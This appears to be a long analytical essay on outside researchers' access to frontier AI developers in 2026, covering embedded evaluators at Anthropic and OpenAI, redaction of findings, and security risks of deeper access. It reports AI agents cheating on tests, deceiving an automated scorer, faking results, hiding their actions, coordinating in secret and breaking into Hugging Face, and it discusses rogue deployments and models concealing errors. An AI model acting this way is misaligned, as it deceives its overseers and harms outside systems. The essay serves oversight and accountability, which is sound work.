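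Researchers are already using the first right to study Google's AI. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch has vetted access for a study of whether the AI-written answers in Google's search results take readers away from news sites. The duties for ChatGPT begin only in January 2027.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The designation rests on the search function, but many conversations don't use it. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission doesn't appear to have separated search from chat. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't settled the question. Other chatbots would need their own designations.

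The university group could try to use Article 40(4) to find out how often GPT-5.6 Sol hides errors from users in Europe. It would have to connect the question to a systemic risk, for example by studying errors in medical advice, and OpenAI might object that those conversations took place outside the search function. Even if the request succeeded, the group would probably get counts rather than conversations. A classifier that reads only the conversation may also miss a well-concealed error, because the answer would look normal. The group would have a better chance of finding such errors in agent logs, where it could compare what the model did with what it told the user.

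## What access do outside researchers have now, and how fast did it come?

In late 2026, an outside researcher's access depends mostly on who they are. A university researcher can use the same models as any customer, perhaps with free credits. Six METR employees have laptops and office space at Anthropic. Most other arrangements fall between these two, and nearly all of the deeper ones began in 2026.

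### Credits and early testing

Researcher credit programmes such as Anthropic's provide the shallowest access. A researcher can afford more prompts than before, but she sees only what a paying customer can see, and the help ends when the credits run out.

Government institutes and a few specialist organisations get models before the public does. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said its outside testers included the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

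Government testers can sometimes get more access. According to OpenAI, in one hacking evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the UK's AI Security Institute switched off the filters that normally catch dangerous hacking requests, so it could measure what the model could do without them. The public doesn't have this kind of access, though Charnock and colleagues include it in AL1, the lowest of their three levels.

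The government agreements also last longer than a single test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing testing by the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Anthropic cites governments' national security expertise, including their knowledge of intelligence analysis and cyberattacks, as one reason for working with them. The agreements resemble standing access, although the White House's reported request in September shows how quickly a government can interfere with them.

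According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have done harm, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone.

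Apollo benefits if people accept this argument, because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. But the Hugging Face incident supports the argument, because it involved agents that OpenAI was running internally. OpenAI's early o3 checkpoints would have solved only part of the problem, since researchers can use them to study how a model develops but not how well the company monitors it.

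### Reviewing risks inside the companies

Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing dangers from its own models and asks outsiders to review the reports. METR carried out several reviews in the year to October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of one report and then began reviewing the next report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers can point out weak reasoning or missing evidence, but they start from a document the company wrote, so they may never hear about a danger the company overlooked.

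METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how their staff used and monitored AI, and how fast they were progressing.

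METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

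The report also used findings from people who had worked inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses in its defences. A member of Anthropic's staff had started that collaboration separately, which suggests that in early 2026 deeper access still depended partly on an insider willing to arrange it.

The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have left without METR telling the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how it designed the project. It still considers the arrangement an improvement on earlier evaluations because it had more direct access to unpublished information.

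The findings were also at least nine weeks old when METR published the report, which describes the situation between 16 February and 16 March. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop in the following months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

But by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had already been breaking into other systems unnoticed for two months. If so, they started about when METR published its report, and a second report in late 2026 would have come too late to help. An assessor who had stayed inside OpenAI might have noticed something, though OpenAI's own staff did not.

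### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR sent Ajeya Cotra and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, along with Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. During six days on site, the three could examine records of the agents' actions, messages to each other and chains of thought.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. METR wrote 91 pages about that week. OpenAI's report covered the full two months in 38 pages, so for most of that period the public has only the company's account.

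METR had asked for more than this soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents. It wanted them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, so they could trace the agents' motives to their training. Logs from one week can show how the agents reasoned, but they are much less useful for finding out why the agents learned to reason that way.

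The investigation still produced important findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack over several days. About 1,200 agents had cooperated to cheat on cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible to solve, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

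METR also concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scoring system worked, so that they could get it to accept their cheating. OpenAI had first reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the tests. A company that believed OpenAI's initial explanation might only lock away the solutions, which would do little about agents that try to deceive the scorer.

These conclusions depend partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The team relied heavily on it to search the logs because reading them by hand was "completely infeasible" in the time available, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Wijk found the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Their caution was reasonable,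 given the advice Sol had left for its future versions.

Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage this investigation, but he expects that to change as models improve. Longer access would let investigators check more of an AI assistant's work. They could also prepare for an emergency by testing how well the assistant analyses logs from incidents people already understand.

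### METR at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access".

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

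METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations, such as SecureBio's review of the risk report, and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove some details. Third-tier evaluators also get access close to an employee's, and their rights to publish are similar to those in the second tier.

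Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. For now, METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Anthropic says its other partnerships are at an early stage and involve more limited access.

Even METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its network). Without customer data, the team can't read the conversations that would show how a problem affects real users. METR has studied some of these conversations through Anthropic's summarising tool, but the tool is poor at finding rare events.

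The restriction on architecture could hinder experiments on the model's internals, since researchers need to know which layers they can examine.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Like those inspectors, METR's researchers stay, so they can investigate problems they discover along the way. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

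Such work can already influence public debate. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions concern over a recent report on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's model development.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's proposal the day it appeared by promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments", OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

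**Apollo Research** will test four claims in two stages: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that tough tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI says Apollo's access will include selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes made during training, and behaviour that the company's monitors flagged (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo has six people and four months for the work.

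**METR** plans two assessments. The first will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. METR can sample checkpoints and read the monitoring records and the model's attempts at tasks. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. The second assessment, agreed only in outline, would test OpenAI's monitoring.

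Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. For six weeks from early December, its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI. They can read raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce is not accepting payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

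**Goodfire** will send researchers to study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. This is probably the deepest technical access of the four, and it goes beyond the black-box and grey-box testing that outsiders had done by January. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting extra help with interpretability.

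Critics say this is far less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages OpenAI's staff send each other. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. That might discourage someone who wanted to report a problem quietly.

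Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI recently fired, had been its technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors really have an employee's access instead of being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak may resent his dismissal, but he knows better than most people what outside investigators need.

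OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. That claim is at least incomplete, since Transluce plans to document its working conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard.

The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce, one of the four assessors, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September that includes independent assessments. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme meets those commitments, but notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

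Access limited to one training run can still be extensive. For OpenAI's largest training run, METR is due to get much of what the university group would want for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it can design its own experiments to draw out bad behaviour. But if Sol came from a different run, METR would have to ask OpenAI to widen the assessment before it could study Sol at the group's request.

Transluce can partly address this problem by requesting more access during the six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

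### How long access took

The table compares how long each arrangement took to get from its starting point to access and then to published findings.

| Arrangement | Starting point | Access | Findings published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | About mid-January 2026, when METR was pitching the idea | For an assessment of 16 February to 16 March | 19 May |
| Hugging Face investigation | Attack on 11 to 13 July | First visit by 31 July, six days in total | 26 August |
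| METR at Anthropic | Pledge on 12 September | Under way by 15 October | METR will publish its assessments |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Pledge on 12 September | Agreement announced 16 November | Two reports planned; four months of work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Pledge on 12 September | Early December | Report planned after six weeks of work |

The Frontier Risk Report took about 18 weeks, including pitching, contracts, analysis and redaction. The starting date in the table is counted back from publication. About five of those weeks came before the period METR assessed, and nine came after. METR wrote a private report for each company, waited for the companies to approve the use of their unpublished information, and then wrote the public version. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication. Analysis and approval overlapped, so the dates don't show how long either took alone.

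The Hugging Face investigation was much faster. METR published its report 44 days after the attack ended. The team first visited in July, so it waited at most 18 days for access and published at least 26 days later. Immediate access would have saved less than half of the total, because the team needed most of the time to analyze its findings and prepare the report.

METR also had the advantage of an existing relationship with OpenAI. It had tested o3 for the company and had just worked with it on the Frontier Risk Report. A university group without that relationship would probably have waited longer for access, if OpenAI had granted it at all.

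The total is close to the 48 days between OpenSAFELY's first call with TPP and its first paper. But in that time the OpenSAFELY team also built a platform that later studies could reuse. METR's investigation gave the people involved experience and contacts, but it left no system that another team could use for the next incident.

The main benefit of standing access in this case would have been a longer and possibly broader investigation, rather than faster entry. Investigators already approved could have started with the logs from May and spent more than six days on them. They might also have examined how training produced the agents' behaviour, if the agreement covered training data.

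The embedded programmes took longer to begin than the emergency investigation. Anthropic gave METR access within 33 days of Amodei's pledge. OpenAI took 65 days to announce its agreements, and Transluce's work was due to start about 80 days after Altman's promise. Bargaining over what assessors could publish caused some of the delay. The negotiations also covered deeper and longer access than METR had in July, so the extra time isn't surprising. It is better to complete such negotiations before an emergency.

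### Which arrangements are standing access?

The next table applies the four tests of standing access. The developers have said little about logging, so the logging column is partly guesswork based on whose computers the researchers use.

| Arrangement | Terms agreed beforehand | Route already works | Every use logged | Users approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research credits | Standard customer terms | Yes, for inputs and outputs | By the developer | For credits, not for deeper study |
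| Government testing | Yes | Yes, for the models supplied | Unclear | Yes |
| Reviews of risk reports | For each review | For each review | Unclear | For each review |
| Frontier Risk Report | For one exercise | For one exercise | Unclear | For one exercise |
| Hugging Face investigation | No | No | Unclear | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, for six people |
| OpenAI's assessors | For agreed questions | For agreed periods | Probably | Yes, for named staff |

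METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to passing all four. If a worrying behaviour appeared tomorrow, its members could start asking questions at once, using systems they already know. A government institute could also react quickly, but perhaps only by testing the model, because its agreements mainly cover what models can do.

OpenAI's assessors are in a weaker position. They could be well placed to investigate a new problem if it fell within one of their assignments. Otherwise they would need OpenAI's permission, as METR did in July, although they would already be on site.

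Neither company's programme gives other researchers access. Six people can't investigate every suspicion about Anthropic's models, and they have their own work to do. A researcher elsewhere who noticed something strange could bring it to METR and hope the team had time to look, but neither she nor anyone who doubted METR's answer could run the analysis themselves.

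## What may outsiders publish when the evidence is a trade secret?

People who doubt an embedded evaluator's answer may not be able to see the evidence for it. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact the report before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

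### Why competitors want the same facts

Suppose the university group got access to OpenAI's training records and found that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned to hide errors because one stage of training rewarded answers that merely looked complete. To convince other researchers, the group would need to describe the tasks in that stage and how OpenAI scored them. A competitor could use that description to improve its own training.

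Test results for an unreleased model help outsiders judge what dangers are coming, but they also show competitors how far ahead the company is. Figures on compute, the processing power used in training, help people forecast future models but also reveal how the company spends its money. Anthropic cites compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it can't publish. It prefers to show such material to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

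Publishing findings without revealing trade secrets can work when the evidence is of little use to a competitor. METR could describe how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face without explaining how to build a better agent. It works much less well when outsiders are studying why a company's research has sped up, because the answer would be very useful to competitors.

### Eleven weeks of data

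METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. That work began before METR's embedded team started at Anthropic and is separate from that arrangement. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research. If AI does much of the research to build its successor, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, and people would have less time to test each model before it helped build the next.

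The answer also mattered for Anthropic's rules. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching that threshold, Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal and to start monitoring all of its AI development.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it saw: test scores for internal models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, and records of how much code people wrote and how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently and did some of the analysis. Anthropic refused a few data requests, and METR called its pipeline of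 information "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express.

Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index of general capability. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

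METR's range is wider than the statistical one, probably because the statistics don't cover every source of uncertainty. METR could be overstating the acceleration, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and the earlier growth may have been unusually slow. It could also be understating the acceleration if automated research is starting to compound.

METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress came from AI. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, staff said that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people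 had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR's report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. The simpler table below draws on METR's public statements, accounts by Mowshowitz and Rodriguez, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic withheld |
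|---|---|---|
| Has progress sped up? | The estimate of 1.9 and its interval, with scores for unreleased models | More detailed estimates |
| Why? | The 80% estimate, the staff polls and the finding about compute | Most of the reasoning behind the 80% |
| Will it continue? | That METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
| What did METR examine? | A summary list | The detailed description |

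Readers can therefore examine some of the evidence that progress has sped up, but much less of the evidence about why, or whether it will continue. Even the finding that progress has sped up depends on data that outsiders can't reproduce. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The sustained acceleration appears when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it had data on newer models.

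### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's conclusions harder for others to check. He gave two reasons for them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR is concerned about.

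The second reason is serious. A public description of methods that have nearly doubled the speed of one company's research, if they exist, could help every other developer speed up too. An outsider who worries about fast AI progress should want some of this information to stay secret. But both reasons favour secrecy, so nobody outside can tell which one justified a particular redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, when its trade secrets were especially valuable.

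The safety argument is mainly a reason to withhold how Anthropic sped up. It is a much weaker reason to withhold whether Anthropic sped up or by how much, and METR was able to publish both. Some investors may have liked the conclusion, but it was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

### Two versions of the August report

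Anthropic had published its own account of the acceleration on 14 August, in a risk report covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report had public and private versions, and METR read both.

The public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

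METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But an estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty can't show that a company is below a threshold of 2, and Anthropic had said so internally. It is hard to see how a competitor could have used the knowledge that Anthropic was unsure. Trade secrecy explains why the company withheld its data, but it doesn't explain why the company expressed more certainty in public than in private.

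Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed this. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR had also seen both versions of an earlier document. But a reviewer with access to unpublished evidence doesn't necessarily check what the company left out. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence about automated research, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to exclude it.

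### Who gets the last word

Publication rules have changed a lot since METR's first work with AI companies. It examined GPT-4 and an early Claude under confidentiality agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes this work as informal pilots or research collaborations and warns readers not to call it auditing. The table shows how the terms have varied since.

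| Work | What the developer could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Keep everything confidential | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
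| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Require narrow redactions, without a veto | METR is to publish its assessments |

Anthropic could have blocked the misalignment review entirely but removed nothing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made only minor changes after the company's comments and kept all their conclusions. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, while METR's acceleration team saw detailed figures on training. How much is redacted may therefore depend more on the subject than on the formal rules.

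A veto can influence a report even if it is never used, because reviewers know it is there. Even without a veto, reviewers may hold back to keep their access. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The investigators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they told readers they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they wrote and redacted the report, according to Reuters.

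Under the new terms for its embedded team, METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the categories Anthropic may remove. But METR's team isn't supposed to see any of these, so the list is either mainly a precaution or incomplete. It is unclear whether the new terms would have prevented the November redactions, many of which probably concerned training methods and compute.

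### The October negotiations

Amodei had also said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI then promised them editorial independence. Reuters, citing two anonymous sources familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

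Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until it had a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

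These replies are compatible with much of what the sources said. A company that can't veto a report can still remove evidence from it, and a contract Reuters saw could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic's different terms for new organisations also make it harder for them to publish criticism, although some caution is understandable when the two sides have never worked together.

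The companies also worried that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. One source said the parties had discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But employees might say less to evaluators with a colleague watching, and the ban could make it harder to produce work like METR's Frontier Risk Report, which was useful partly because the same organisation had examined four companies.

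On 14 October METR published its own approach to risk assessment. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. For the November assessment, METR applied this approach by keeping the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

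METR also has a more demanding standard, evidence transparency, which requires that readers be able to assess the evidence themselves, compare it with evidence from elsewhere and reach their own conclusions. METR said that its November report fell short of this standard, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal. Readers had been better able to judge its Frontier Risk Report in May, because METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

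### What a reader can infer

Readers who can't see the evidence have to ask how likely METR would have been to reach the same conclusion if it were false. The conclusion is more credible because METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, since research tends to bring diminishing returns. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had also expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access and free model use. McCandlish, who could presumably see the full evidence, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

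Most of the METR staff on the project believed that progress had roughly doubled, but significant disagreements remained. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. An outsider can't tell whether the dissenters had the better argument.

It seems reasonable to accept that Anthropic's progress has sped up, since part of the evidence is public and the company largely agrees. The 80% estimate deserves less confidence, because readers can't see most of the reasoning and METR called it highly uncertain. The finding about bottlenecks deserves even less, because METR changed its mind about them several times as it learned more, and further information might have changed it again.

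In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published six weeks before METR's November report, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that people are too quick to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. An auditor checks standardised claims by settled methods, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If evaluators publish only their judgements, other researchers can't find the mistakes in them and the methods won't improve. METR's report shows how hard this is to avoid, even for an organisation whose staff have thought carefully about the problem.

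### Three possible remedies

One remedy would be to let a second reviewer read the full report, starting with the version of about 100 pages that METR gave Anthropic. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that METR is wrong, and the second reviewer is equally reliable, the chance that both are wrong would be 4% only if their errors were independent. They wouldn't be, because both would rely on data from the same company. The reviewer would therefore need to be able to request more data and interview other staff. It would also help if Anthropic didn't choose the reviewer. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the company and read the full report.

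Outsiders could also publish the evidence later. A training method may be worth less to competitors after a year, since they may have found it themselves by then. Readers could also check whether METR was right to predict that no major bottleneck would appear within 12 months, and whether its reasons were good. This would help them decide how much to trust METR next time, but it would do little for anyone who has to decide now. If the pace of progress really has doubled, a year's delay covers what used to be two years of progress. Some methods might also remain dangerous to publish for longer than a year.

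The parties could also agree on categories of redaction in advance, which would prevent some arguments, but only if the categories were narrow. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other developers. In a study of what accelerates AI development, that category could cover nearly all the evidence. It would be better if the parties also agreed on what the evaluator may always publish, such as ratios in place of absolute figures. The 1.9 estimate, for example, shows how much progress has sped up without revealing the methods behind it. For each redacted item, the evaluator could state which way the evidence pointed and how much the conclusion depended on it, although METR found that some redactions were hard to describe without giving away the secret.

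Someone would still have to apply the categories. OpenSAFELY's checkers remove numbers that could identify patients, and they normally have no stake in what a study finds. Anthropic, by contrast, decided what to remove from a report about itself. A neutral checker could handle disputed passages but would have to know the company's secrets. Secure enclaves, hardware that can prove which code it ran, might let outsiders confirm a calculation without seeing the data, but they couldn't settle how to interpret an interview.

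If the university group negotiates access to GPT-5.6 Sol's training records, it should ask in advance for the right to publish whether Sol conceals errors, how often, and what general kind of training caused the behavior. OpenAI could keep the exact tasks and scoring rules secret, but a second reviewer would need to see them to check the explanation.

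## Would deeper access make models easier to steal or misuse?

In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA, then its newest language model, to approved outside researchers. The complete model, including the weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Of the leaks and thefts that Hurel and colleagues describe in RUSI's framework for secure outside access, this one comes closest to what developers fear from outside research. But Meta had given the researchers copies of the model, while under structured access they would have had only their results to leak.

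Structured access still leaves several dangers. It helps to keep them apart, because a measure that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

| Danger | What someone would gain | How much data would have to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | A copy to run and alter without limits | Perhaps a terabyte |
| Leakage of know-how | Facts about the model's design or training, or enough outputs to train an imitation | Anything from a sentence to several gigabytes |
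| Misuse with safeguards off | Help with a crime, such as hacking | One answer |
| A stolen account | Whatever the researcher could do | Depends on the researcher's access |

### RUSI's ratings

The RUSI framework draws on consultations and three workshops, involving 39 experts in total. It lists seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and accounts that stay open after the work has ended. Hurel and colleagues rate these risks low, medium or high for different types of access.

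Sending prompts and reading outputs ranks among the least risky types of access, though a competitor can still use the outputs to train an imitation. Permission to change the model's internals is the riskiest, because an intruder could alter how the model behaves. Stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make every other risk worse.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The high rating for changing internals also depends on how the system works, because tampering is most dangerous when the altered model later serves other people. A closed version of NDIF could give each researcher a separate copy to change, which the developer would later delete, so customers would never use the altered model.

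The real-world examples cited for this risk provide little evidence about outside evaluators. OpenAI alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its API to train an imitation. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Hackers stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to reach its clients' data. None of these cases involved an evaluator working through a controlled interface. That is only weak evidence that such interfaces are safe, since few outsiders have had deep access and companies disclose few incidents.

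Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls. For example, a developer might isolate fine-tuning from its other systems, while the developer and evaluator both review the session logs and agree on when the evaluator must destroy data. They also want developers and evaluators to use the same terms for levels of access, share standards for granting and revoking it, and collect evidence on incidents so that they can correct the ratings.

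The paper warns against blanket restrictions and recommends treating secure access as the infrastructure that makes evaluation possible. But its framework doesn't define how much access or security is enough, so a developer that wants to refuse a request can still cite a "high" rating in the table to justify it.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that access end on a fixed date and that credentials expire automatically. This seems to conflict with standing access, which is supposed to be ready at any time. A developer could do both by keeping the agreement and vetting in force but leaving accounts switched off until a question came up, then turning one on for a few weeks.

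### How much data can leave

A developer can't take back a stolen model, and the thief can remove its safeguards. The best-known scale for protecting model weights is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research organisation, which Hurel and colleagues cite. The report defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 stops most routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 stops most of the operations they treat as a top priority. A research interface that connects to the weights needs to meet the same level as the rest of the developer's defences, or attackers will get in through the interface.

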